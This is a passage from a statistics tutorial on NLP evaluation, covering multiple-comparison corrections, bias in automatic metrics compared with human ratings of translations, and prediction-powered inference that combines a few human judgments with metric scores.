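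Fourteen clusters are few, so Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times, and five or six pairs were unresolved in 99.9% of the resamples. The count depends more on how clusters are defined. Splitting each subject in half gave five unresolved pairs, and grouping the questions by difficulty gave nine. The correction is appropriate if the claim is about academic knowledge in general, because another benchmark would have had other subjects. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects, the correction is unnecessary and the right count is four unresolved pairs.

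### Significance on one kind of text

Clustering matters when the test set covers too little of the intended kind of text. Sometimes it contains none of it. The parser experiment by Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that a p-value near 0.05 on newspaper text was no guide to the winner on the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of American prose. They also checked two other sections of the same newspaper. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the winner on section 23 won again:

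| p-value on section 23 | Brown corpus | Section 24 | Section 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04–0.08 | 48% | 74% | 83% |
| 0.02–0.04 | 51% | 78% | 87% |
| 0.01–0.02 | 54% | 92% | 88% |
| 0.005–0.01 | 56% | 85% | 92% |
| 0.0025–0.005 | 60% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.00125–0.0025 | 73% | 95% | 97% |

Even test sets from the same source sometimes disagree about which system is better. When a one-sided p-value is 0.05, the same system should win on a second test set of the same size and source about 88% of the time, if nothing else is known about the two systems. At p = 0.002, it should win about 98% of the time. The values in the two newspaper columns are somewhat lower than these, and those in the Brown column are far lower. A longer newspaper test set would shrink the p-values without making them more informative about fiction or essays.

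The direct remedy is to test on each kind of text the paper makes claims about and report the results separately. To claim that system A is better across domains in general, a researcher has to treat each domain as one observation, so a handful of domains is a very small sample. If A wins in all five domains tested, the two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625. If it wins in six out of six, p = 0.031.

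### Many tests at once

A paper that reports results on five domains with four metrics contains 20 tests. If A and B are equal and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Metrics computed on the same outputs are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests has to reach p < 0.0025. The probability of one or more false positives is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also lowers power, because the observed gap has to be 3.02 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. A test that had 80% power has about 41% after the correction, and restoring 80% power takes about 1.9 times as many inputs. For the 40 model comparisons that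 Kotawala examined, the factor is 2.11, and the number of unresolved pairs rises from 11 to 14.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/$m$, where $m$ is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/($m$ − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose five metrics give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only the smallest passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the three smallest pass.

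The guarantee holds because, if $k$ of the $m$ null hypotheses are true, the procedure tests at most $m - k$ others before it reaches a true one. The threshold for that first true null hypothesis is therefore at most 0.05/$k$. A false positive requires at least one of the $k$ p-values for true null hypotheses to fall below 0.05/$k$, which has a probability of at most 5%. Holm gains the most power over Bonferroni when many of the differences are real. With 20 tests and one real difference, the second threshold is 0.0026 instead of 0.0025, so the two methods have practically the same power.

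Both methods require a list of tests made in advance. A leaderboard of ten systems has 45 pairs, nine of them between neighbouring systems, and a researcher who decides which count to correct for after seeing the p-values partly undoes the correction.

### Choosing after seeing the results

The number of comparisons should include unreported tests. A researcher who computes five metrics and reports only the one on which A looks best has run five tests. If the metrics are independent and the systems are equally good, at least one metric will show a significant advantage for A about 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single two-sided test at the 5% level. Picking the most favorable of several test sets has the same effect.

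Picking the best training run inflates the score. The best of ten runs scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if ROUGE has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, reporting the best of ten adds about 0.77 points even though the system has not improved. That is more than A's lead over B. If the researcher trained B only once, the comparison is unfair to B, whichever significance test is used.

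Researchers can change an LLM judge or its prompt in minutes. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data. For 31% of the hypotheses tested, some choice of model and prompt produced labels that led to an incorrect conclusion. Deliberately selecting the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

If the researcher records everything tried, a permutation test can account for the choice of which metric to report. After each random swap of the system labels, the test computes the gap on all five metrics, divides each gap by its standard error and keeps only the largest result. The p-value is the share of swaps in which this largest value is at least as big as the observed value for the reported metric. Because the swaps preserve the correlation between metrics, this test usually has more power than a Bonferroni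 correction.

No such record exists for a public test set that hundreds of groups have used to choose among their systems. O'Connor lists tuning on test sets and reusing one test set across many papers among the confounds for which language processing has no statistical model. A group can still protect its own comparison by making every choice on development data and running the significance test once, on inputs that played no part in those choices.

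## When a significant metric difference reflects better text

Suppose a researcher avoids all of these problems. A and B have several training runs each, the articles are unrelated, and A scores significantly higher on ROUGE in a single planned test (p = 0.001). Whether people would also prefer A's summaries depends on how well ROUGE matches human judgments of these two systems.

Let F be the metric's score and Y the average rating that people would give, both on the same scale. For any pair of systems,

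$$\mathbb{E}[F_A - F_B] = \mathbb{E}[Y_A - Y_B] + b,$$

where b is the metric bias. More articles bring the observed metric gap closer to the left-hand side, which raises the power of the test but leaves b unchanged. If A truly leads by 0.6 ROUGE points but readers prefer B, the rise in power from 27% on 500 articles to 77% on 2,000 only makes a significant result for the wrong system more likely.

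A bias that affects both systems equally cancels out, so b contains only the bias that favors one of them. For example, ROUGE's reliance on shared words hurts the system that paraphrases more. A language model judge may favor text from the same model. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) reports that GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-based relative of GEMBA, gave high scores to faulty translations by GPT-4.

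### Noisy people and biased metrics

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, argue that a biased metric can still be a better guide than human ratings. An average of human ratings is unbiased if human judgment is the standard, but it is noisy because ratings vary widely and cost money to collect. A metric average is biased but hardly varies from one test set to the next.

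Suppose people would on average rate A 2 points higher than B on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings have a standard deviation of 28.8 points, as in the 2019 WMT evaluation. The table compares human ratings with two invented metrics, one that understates A's lead by 1 point and one that understates it by 2.5:

| Evidence | Expected lead for A | Standard error | Chance of ranking B first |
|---|---|---|---|
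| 600 ratings per system | 2.0 | 1.66 | 11% |
| Metric with bias −1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| Same metric, four times the texts | 1.0 | 0.2 | almost 0 |
| Metric with bias −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 89% |
| Same metric, four times the texts | −0.5 | 0.2 | 99% |

The metric with the smaller bias is far more reliable than 600 human ratings per system. With enough test data, a metric picks the wrong system only if its bias favors the worse system and is larger than the gap between the systems in human judgments. More test data therefore makes the right choice more likely unless such a bias exceeds the gap, in which case it makes the wrong choice more likely. A given bias is most likely to cause a wrong choice when the two systems are close in quality, which is also when it is hardest to detect with human ratings.

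### Splitting a metric's errors

Wei and Jia measured the bias on 261 systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019, which form 1,324 pairs. Their observed error is the share of pairs in which the metric and the human ratings favor different systems. They split it into three parts:

$$\text{observed error} = c_0 \times \text{noise} + \text{bias} + c_1 \times \text{variance}$$

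Noise is the probability that the average human rating ranks a pair of systems wrongly because the number of ratings is limited. Bias is 1 if the metric would rank the wrong system higher even with unlimited test data, and 0 otherwise. Variance is the probability that the metric ranks the pair differently on a finite test set than it would with unlimited data.

The weights $c_0$ and $c_1$ account for errors that cancel each other. The weight $c_1$ is 1 when the metric's long-run choice is right, because variance then adds to the error, and −1 when that choice is wrong, because a chance deviation from it then gives the right answer. The weight $c_0$ is twice the probability that the metric picks the truly better system, minus 1. It is close to zero when the metric's choice is close to random, because a human mistake is then about as likely to create an agreement as a disagreement.

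Wei and Jia estimated each part with 10,000 bootstrap draws and averaged over all pairs:

| Metric | Observed error | From noise | From bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.102 | 0.003 | 0.086 | 0.013 |
| chrF | 0.124 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| BLEURT | 0.128 | 0.005 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| BLEU | 0.141 | 0.008 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| TER | 0.184 | 0.002 | 0.173 | 0.009 |

BLEURT was trained on human ratings from earlier WMT years, so its row covers only the 2019 pairs. Bias makes up 84% of BERTScore's error and 90% of BLEU's. Even with unlimited test data and perfect human rankings, none of these metrics would improve by more than about two percentage points.

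The values in the bias column are probably somewhat too high. The bootstrap treats the collected ratings as the whole population, so the "true" winner of each pair is whichever system those ratings favor. If the ratings rank a close pair wrongly, a metric that ranks it correctly counts as biased. Wei and Jia estimate that about 5% of the human rankings are wrong, so such errors could account for part of BERTScore's 8.6%.

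BERTScore's remaining error is about the same as that of 600 human ratings per system. Someone who can collect only 200 ratings per system would therefore, on average, choose the better translation system more often with BERTScore than with those ratings. This finding comes from systems built before 2020 that translated into English. In summarization, Wei and Jia found much larger biases.

### What human evaluation can detect

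Ratings would vary even if annotators never erred, because some texts are better than others. Wei and Jia separate the two sources of variation by comparing repeated ratings of the same translation. For 2019, the standard deviation was 21.4 points for annotator noise and 19.3 for the true quality of the translations. Because the variances add, the total standard deviation was 28.8, so one rating from a noiseless annotator would be worth about 2.2 ordinary ones.

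They then calculated how many ratings such an annotator would need to detect a given gap. For a 1-point gap, the answer was at least 10,000. The sample-size formula for unpaired ratings gives nearly the same figure:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+1.645)^2 \times 19.27^2}{1^2} \approx 9{,}650 \text{ per system}$$

Ordinary annotators would need about 21,600 ratings. The value 1.645 corresponds to 95% power. Wei and Jia call β = 0.95 the false negative rate, but the calculation makes sense only if 0.95 is the power. At the usual 80% power, the noiseless annotator would need about 5,800 ratings per system, and a paired design would need fewer. Even these numbers are far beyond most budgets, and the gaps that matter are often small. For example, the top five Chinese-to-English systems at WMT 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

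Even at a large company, human ratings are often too few to show a significant difference between systems. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, published the ratings that Microsoft had collected to decide which translation models to release. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analyzed 4,004 comparisons from this data, with about 600 ratings per system. For English to German, at least 95% of comparisons were significant only when the gap between systems exceeded 3.5 points, while the median gap was 0.7. For English to French, the figures were 3.8 and 1.2. In most of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, fewer than half of the results were significant.

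Wei and colleagues estimate that reliable answers would take two to ten times as many ratings. This estimate may be slightly too high because they used an unpaired test. According to Kocmi and colleagues, annotators had rated both systems on the same sentences, so a paired test was possible and would have detected more differences.

Researchers can collect fewer ratings by testing during data collection, provided they plan the tests in advance and use a stricter threshold. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, three planned tests at a threshold of 0.0221 replaced one test at 0.05. Collection stopped at the first significant result, or when a p-value above 0.5 made one look very unlikely. This design needed an average of 990 ratings per comparison to match the power of a fixed 1,200, or 18% fewer. It lost some power on the closest pairs, so it suits teams willing to call such pairs a tie.

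Metrics reach significance much more easily than human ratings do. In Wei and Jia's data, BERTScore differed significantly for more than half of the system pairs whose human ratings did not. Some of these differences are real but were missed because there were too few ratings, and others come from bias in the metric. Readers cannot tell the two apart from the p-value.

### Checking significant results against people

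Graham and colleagues compared the results of significance tests with human judgments for every system in two WMT 2012 tasks. They collected adequacy and fluency ratings through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and removed unreliable workers, which left more than 1,000 ratings of each kind per system. They tested every pair of systems for a significant difference in adequacy and used fluency to break ties. They also ran a randomization test and two versions of the bootstrap on four metrics (BLEU, NIST, TER and METEOR, which also matches words to a reference).

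For Spanish to English, the best metric was NIST, which matched human judgments on 54 of 66 pairs (82%). For English to Spanish, the best was BLEU, which matched them on 34 of 55 pairs (62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 75%). Because that interval includes 50%, Graham and colleagues concluded that the tests were effectively no better than a coin toss. The three tests agree so closely that using a different one would not have helped.

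The coin-toss comparison is harsh if each verdict has three possible values (A better, B better or no significant difference), since a blind guess would be right only a third of the time. Some of the disagreements may also be real differences that the human evaluation failed to detect, because with about 1,480 adequacy ratings per system, an unpaired test has 80% power only for gaps of at least a tenth of a standard deviation. The 62% still shows that people often disagreed with the conclusion of a sound test on a popular metric.

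Kocmi and colleagues had a much larger sample of 3,344 system pairs, covering 101 languages. They calculated how often each metric favored the system with the higher human average, first for all pairs and then only for pairs with a significant metric gap by the paired bootstrap. The last column gives the share of the nonsignificant pairs in which people did find a significant difference:

| Metric | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, significant gaps | Real differences among nonsignificant gaps |
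|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 87.9% | 20.9% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 85.4% | 27.3% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 83.4% | 27.4% |

Counting only statistically significant differences raised every metric's agreement with human judgments by about ten percentage points. Even so, about one significant BLEU difference in six favored the system that people rated lower, compared with one in twenty for COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations. Noise in the average human ratings explains only some of these reversals. Among the 1,717 system pairs for which people found a significant difference, BLEU favored the lower-rated system in 203. The median BLEU difference in those 203 pairs was 1.3 points, which many researchers would trust.

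Gao and colleagues repeated this kind of check in August 2026 with newer metrics. They treated all the human-rated segments of a WMT dataset as the population, so the true gap in human ratings between any two systems was known. From the 2024 Czech-to-Ukrainian data, they repeatedly drew 880 segments and compared a test on all 880 MetricX scores with a test on the human ratings of only 80 segments. If MetricX were unbiased, its test should have had more power for every pair of systems, since it used 11 times as many segments. For some human gaps, its test had less power because MetricX understated or reversed the difference in human ratings.

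They also computed 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA's scores alone. The intervals were very narrow and contained the true human gap only about 30% of the time. An interval can miss the true gap even when GEMBA favors the right system, if GEMBA misjudges the size of the lead, so the 70% miss rate does not mean that GEMBA favored the wrong system 70% of the time. More data would make the coverage worse. A 95% interval covers the truth 30% of the time if the bias is about 2.5 standard errors. With four times as many segments, the standard error halves, so the same bias is 5 standard errors and the coverage falls to about 0.1%. Intervals that combined GEMBA's scores with a few human ratings had coverage close to 95%.

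### How large a gap people agree with

A statistically significant metric difference can be too small for people to notice or can favor the wrong system. Requiring a minimum difference is a natural but limited remedy, because a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed this with counterexamples. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) developed a way to count how often a threshold accepts differences that people do not find significant and rejects differences that they do. According to Kocmi and colleagues, Mathur and colleagues found that for a quarter of the system pairs 3 to 5 BLEU points apart, people either saw no significant difference or preferred the lower-scoring system.

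Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, estimated thresholds from 6,530 system pairs, an extension of the Microsoft data. For each size of gap, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps and calculated how often the metric and the human average favored the same system. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results. The table gives the gap at which the curve reaches each level of agreement:

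| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

CometKiwi is a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation. These numbers are useful for comparing metrics, for example to see that half a COMET point is about as trustworthy as two BLEU points. As absolute thresholds they are rough. Before the smoothing, BLEU needed a gap of about 3.5 points to reach 80% agreement, against 2.34 after it. The curve is

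$$f(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1+e^{-\varphi_2 x}},$$

where $\varphi_1$ is the highest agreement that the metric can reach. At a gap of zero it gives $\varphi_1/2$, which is less than 50% for any metric with a ceiling below 100%. A coin toss would do better, so the values for very small gaps come from the shape of the curve.

The thresholds also depend on how the two systems are related. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched the human ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. The 90% figure probably overstates BLEU's reliability. According to the 2021 paper, Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new models to have people evaluate, so the data omit models that people would have preferred despite a lower BLEU score. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so the thresholds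 may not hold for many current translation systems.

A large gap in metric scores on a small test set may be due to chance, so a significance test is still needed. Kocmi and colleagues recommend reporting the gap, the significance test and the estimated agreement with human judgments together.

*Beyond Correlation* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023) sets a stricter standard by requiring a significant difference in the human ratings themselves. It uses WMT data from 2019 to 2022 and includes only pairs of systems with at least 250 rated sentences in common. The human ratings differed significantly 56% of the time when BLEU differed by 2 points, 70% of the time at 5 points, and 91% at 10 points. Kocmi and colleagues object in the 2024 paper that the method ignores direction, so the 56% may include pairs in which people preferred the system with the lower BLEU score.

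These probabilities depend on how many ratings WMT collected. With more ratings, the human test would have found more significant differences, and a smaller BLEU gap would have been enough for the same probability. The thresholds therefore partly measure the power of the human evaluation, which may also be why they vary so much. For an 80% chance of a significant human difference, the BLEU gap had to be 8.0 points for translation into English but 3.6 for a group of twelve languages that includes German, Czech and Russian. In the 2022 data, the gap had to be 10 points for news and 23 for e-commerce texts, so no single number could serve as a rule of thumb across these cases.

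Lo and colleagues suggest that the popular 2-point rule may go back to Koehn's experiment with small test sets. But Koehn used BLEU scores on a larger set, not human ratings, to identify the better system.

### When the human ratings are biased

So far the comparison has used human ratings as the standard, but Wei and Jia give reasons to doubt them. At WMT, asking annotators about grammar produced a different ranking from asking whether the translation conveyed the meaning of the reference. Measuring how much editing a translation needs can produce yet another. Professional linguists also notice errors that crowd workers miss. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, add that annotators may disagree for good reasons, such as a phrase being right in one dialect and wrong in another, or a sentence being shown without the context needed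 to judge it.

If the raters or the question are unsuitable, the average human rating is itself biased, and collecting more ratings does not remove the bias. In 2018, Microsoft researchers found no significant difference between their system's Chinese-to-English translations and human translations, and announced that machine translation had reached human parity. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a re-evaluation of the same translations, in which bilingual evaluators saw each Chinese sentence with the human translation, Microsoft's output and Google's output side by side, and ranked the three. According to Wei and colleagues, the alternative evaluations found significant differences that contradicted the claim of parity.

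Low power may have played a part in the dispute too. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) calculates that the power of one 2018 evaluation was as low as 0.081, and advises collecting ratings of at least 385 distinct translations. Rating the same few translations many times averages out the annotators' noise, but it doesn't show how the systems perform on other texts. If ratings vary as much as they did at WMT 2019, 385 translations per system would give an unpaired test 80% power only for gaps of about 5.8 points or more, so 385 is a bare minimum for claiming a tie.

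Metrics are sometimes right when human ratings disagree with them. At WMT 2020, the initial human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about a pair of systems, and a manual re-evaluation supported the metrics. Wei and Jia attribute this to noise in the initial ratings. They also cite a 2021 study in which some metrics agreed better with professional linguists than crowd workers did. If professional judgments are the standard, crowd ratings are biased as well as noisy, and the figure of 600 ratings per system understates the value of a metric like BERTScore wherever its errors are smaller than the crowd workers' errors. Researchers who check a metric against human ratings should therefore choose raters and a question that match the intended use of the text before deciding how many ratings to collect.

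## Adding a few human judgments to metric scores

An average of a few hundred human ratings is noisy, and an average of metric scores is precise but biased. Prediction-powered inference estimates quality from the human ratings and uses the metric only to correct for chance in which texts people rated.

### Correcting a human average

Suppose people rate 200 of the 10,000 summaries that a system has written. The 200 may be better than the rest by chance. If a metric scores all 10,000 and its average on the 200 is higher than its overall average, the average human rating is probably too high and should be lowered a little.

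Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, turned this idea into an estimator, using a statistical technique called control variates. They rescale the metric so that its scores $g$ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all outputs. From each human judgment $y_i$ they subtract a multiple of the metric score and average the results:

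$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \alpha\, g_i\right)$$

Because $g$ averages zero over all outputs, the subtraction does not shift the expected result, even if the metric is poor. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the covariance between the metric and an output's true quality, meaning the average rating that unlimited annotators would give it. The metric must score far more outputs than people rate, because otherwise its overall average is as uncertain as the human average and the method gains nothing.

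How much the method gains depends on two numbers. One is $\rho$, the correlation between the metric and true quality. The other is $\gamma$, the variance that annotators add by disagreeing, divided by the variance of true quality. The estimator reduces the number of judgments needed by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}.$$

Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator built from the same judgments and scores has a lower worst-case variance than theirs. They then used Mechanical Turk to collect 10,000 judgments of news summaries and answers to open-ended questions. On this data, their estimator reduced the number of judgments needed by only 7 to 13%, a factor of 1.08 to 1.15.

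One reason was that the metrics were weak. ROUGE-L gave low scores to many good answers as well as bad ones, and 56% of the 1,455 distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5. A correct definition of onomatopoeia scored 0.23 because it was worded differently from the reference.

The other reason was annotator noise. For most of the questions annotators were asked, $\gamma$ was between 0.6 and 1.2. Even a perfect metric cannot predict this noise, so the factor cannot exceed $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 2 when $\gamma$ is 1. The WMT 2019 ratings that Wei and Jia analyzed have a $\gamma$ of about 1.2, so a perfect metric could have replaced at most 45% of them.

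Chaganty and colleagues report higher factors for a perfect metric, from 2.38 to 7.25, but these are probably too optimistic. They simulated the perfect metric by averaging the two or three ratings each output received. That average includes the rating it is supposed to predict, so it also predicts part of that rating's noise. With noiseless annotators and the existing metrics, they estimate a factor of 1.42 to 1.69.

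Asking annotators a better question can reduce the noise in their judgments. When they edited a summary until it was acceptable, instead of rating its overall quality from 1 to 3, $\gamma$ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. For one summarizer, the factor rose from 1.06 to 1.15. An edited summary cost about $0.40 and a rating about $0.15. By the formulas, editing needs about 37% fewer judgments to reach the same precision relative to the spread in quality, but costs about two-thirds more in total. The amount of editing is also a different measure of quality from an overall rating, so a researcher should choose it only if it is the right measure.

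### The estimator for two systems

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general version of the method in 2023 and named it prediction-powered inference. Gao and colleagues apply it to the difference between two systems. Let $D_j$ be the human score of A minus that of B on input $j$, and $G_j$ the same difference in metric scores. People have judged both outputs on $L$ inputs, and the metric has also scored both outputs on $U$ further inputs. The estimated human difference is

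$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unjudged}} G_j \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{judged}} \left(D_j - \lambda G_j\right).$$

The sum over the unjudged inputs is the metric's estimate of A's lead, multiplied by a weight λ. The sum over the judged inputs is the correction, which measures the difference between human judgment and the weighted metric. If the metric overstates A's lead by $b$ points on average, the unjudged inputs add $\lambda b$ to the estimate and the correction subtracts $\lambda b$. The bias therefore cancels for any fixed λ, even if $b$ is unknown.

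The cancellation requires the judged inputs to be drawn at random from the same pool as the unjudged ones. If annotators rate only the short articles and the metric favors A mainly on long ones, the correction is wrong. The metric must also not have been trained on the ratings used for the correction, since it would then look more accurate on the judged inputs than it is on the others.

Writing $\bar D$ and $\bar G$ for averages, the same estimator is

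$$\hat\delta = \bar D_{\text{judged}} + \lambda\left(\bar G_{\text{unjudged}} - \bar G_{\text{judged}}\right),$$

which is the human average plus an adjustment for luck in the choice of judged inputs. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{L} - \frac{2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(D,G)}{L} + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{U}\right).$$

As λ varies, this traces a parabola that opens upward. At λ = 0 it equals the variance of the human judgments alone, so its lowest point cannot be above that. The lowest point is at

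$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,G)}{(1+L/U)\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{L}\left(1-\frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho_D^2\right),$$

where $\rho_D$ is the correlation between the human and metric differences. A useless metric has a correlation of zero, so its weight is zero and the estimate is just the human average.

If people have judged 200 inputs, the metric has scored another 800, and $\rho_D$ is 0.6, the variance falls by 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288, or 29%. This gives the same precision as 200/0.712 ≈ 281 judged inputs without the metric. If the human and metric differences both have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best weight λ is 0.48, and the standard error falls from 1.41 to 1.19. The power to detect a true lead of 4 points rises from 81% to 92%. With λ = 1, the variance would be 5% higher than with human judgments alone.

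Suppose that people rate A 2.5 points higher on the 200 judged inputs, while the metric puts A ahead by 3 points there and by 4 points on the other 800. The judged inputs were slightly less favorable to A than the others, so the estimate rises to 2.5 + 0.48 × 1 ≈ 3.0. If the metric added 10 points to A's score on every input, A's metric leads would be 13 and 14, and the estimate would still be 3.0.

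### How it performed on translations

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets, in the same resampling experiment that showed GEMBA's own intervals rarely contain the true human difference. Each time, they drew 800 unjudged segments and 20 to 200 judged ones. The combined intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. With MetricX, the combined test consistently had more power than the test on human ratings alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals, but much less than MetricX did.

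These results hold for a moderate number of judged inputs. With very few, the simplest version of the test, a Z-test that divides the estimate by its estimated standard error, produces too many false alarms. Gao and colleagues simulated two equal systems 10,000 times with 20 judged and 800 unjudged inputs, testing one-sided at the 0.05 level. The heavy-tailed data in the table contain more extreme differences than normal data:

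| Correlation of differences | Data | Type I error, Z-test | Type I error, permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | normal | 0.072 | 0.049 |
| 0.3 | heavy-tailed | 0.088 | 0.051 |
| 0.7 | normal | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| 0.7 | heavy-tailed | 0.123 | 0.049 |

When the Z-test used the true variances and covariance, its error rate fell to between 0.041 and 0.052, so the problem is mainly in estimating these quantities from 20 inputs. The formula for the standard error subtracts a squared covariance, and the square of a noisy estimate is on average too large, so the standard error comes out too small. The problem is worse for better metrics because the subtracted part is larger. A Z-test on human ratings alone does not need the covariance, and its error rate never exceeded 0.059.

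The permutation version randomly flips the signs of $D_j$ and $G_j$ together for each input, which is equivalent to swapping the labels of the two systems. It re-estimates λ after each round of flips. Before flipping, it subtracts the average metric difference from every $G_j$, because a biased metric can favor one system even when people rate the two equally, and leaving that bias in can make the test too cautious. The test assumes that the pairs of differences are distributed symmetrically around their average, and occasional disastrous outputs from one system would violate this assumption. Gao and colleagues found that the Z-test had more power, especially with few judged inputs, but part of that advantage comes from its higher rate of false positives. The permutation test is safer with fewer than about 100 judged inputs.

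### How much annotation a metric saves

When the unjudged inputs far outnumber the judged ones, the share of human judgments that a metric saves is $\rho_D^2$. Gao and colleagues average this over all pairs of systems in a dataset and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.15 means that a study needs about 15% fewer judged inputs for the same precision. These are the ratios of the best metric in each dataset and of BLEU:

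| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving ratio | BLEU's saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX-XL | 0.155 | 0.013 |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX-XXL | 0.135 | 0.014 |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.093 | 0.005 |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 0.003 |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 0.124 | 0.043 |

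The correlation of 0.6 in the example above would give a ratio of 0.36, about twice the best figure in the table. The savings of 9 to 19% are close to the 7 to 13% found in the 2018 study, although translation metrics have improved a great deal since then. The comparison is rough because the 2018 study estimated one system's score at a time and did not include translation.

Automatic metrics predict human ratings of one system's outputs better than they predict differences in ratings between two systems. In the Czech-to-Ukrainian data, the average metric had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings of single outputs and 0.25 with the differences. This is probably because people and metrics both give low scores to hard sentences, and pairing removes this shared effect. Pairing therefore helps less when human ratings are combined with a metric. Ignoring the pairs raised the variance by 56%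 for human ratings alone and by 33% for the combined estimate. Pairing was still the better design for nearly every combination of systems and metric.

Gao and colleagues also checked the saving ratio against actual savings. For each pair of systems, they found how many judged inputs the test needed for 80% power, with and without each metric. Across metrics, total savings correlated with the saving ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

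The ratio does not depend on the sign of the correlation, so a metric that reliably scored the worse output higher would still save annotation, with a negative λ. The ratio also does not measure how well the metric agrees with human raters on which systems are better. In the Japanese-to-English data, BLEU's system-level correlation with human ratings was 0.94, but its saving ratio was only 0.016.

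### Planning the number of judgments

A researcher can include the metric in the sample-size calculation. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the required number of judgments for a fixed pool of unjudged inputs. Let $n_0 = (2.80\,\sigma/\delta)^2$ be the number needed without a metric, from the earlier formula for 80% power. With $U$ unjudged inputs, their result becomes

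$$n = \frac{1}{2}\left(n_0 - U + \sqrt{(n_0-U)^2 + 4\,U n_0\,(1-\rho_D^2)}\right).$$

For a very large $U$ this approaches $n_0(1-\rho_D^2)$, which is their rule of thumb. The rule can be far too optimistic when the pool is small. Take human differences with a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.6:

| True difference | Judged inputs without metric | With 800 unjudged inputs | With an unlimited pool |
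|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 196 | 136 | 125 |
| 1 point | 3,136 | 2,891 | 2,007 |

For the 1-point difference, using 800 unjudged inputs reduces the number of human judgments needed by only 8%, while using 50,000 would reduce it by 35%. Metrics that need no reference translation, such as CometKiwi, make a large pool easier to build because any source text can be added.

The correlation is uncertain. If a pilot study of 50 judged inputs gives 0.4, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.14 to 0.61, so the metric might reduce the number of judgments needed by 2% to 37%. A cautious researcher would plan for the smallest reduction, or start by assuming none.

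Chen and colleagues also note that no asymptotically unbiased estimator of one system's average score can beat the limit of $1-\rho^2$ if quality rises linearly with the metric. If the relation is curved, as when a metric separates bad outputs from good ones but not good ones from excellent ones, fitting the curve to the judged inputs first can save more human judgments.

### Judges that answer pass or fail

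LLM judges often give a yes/no verdict, such as whether a summary is free of factual errors. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good summaries but also 30% of bad ones. If 80% of a system's summaries are good, the judge passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of them. Running the calculation backwards recovers the true share. If $m$ is the share of outputs that the judge passes, $a$ the share of good outputs it passes and $b$ the share of bad ones, then

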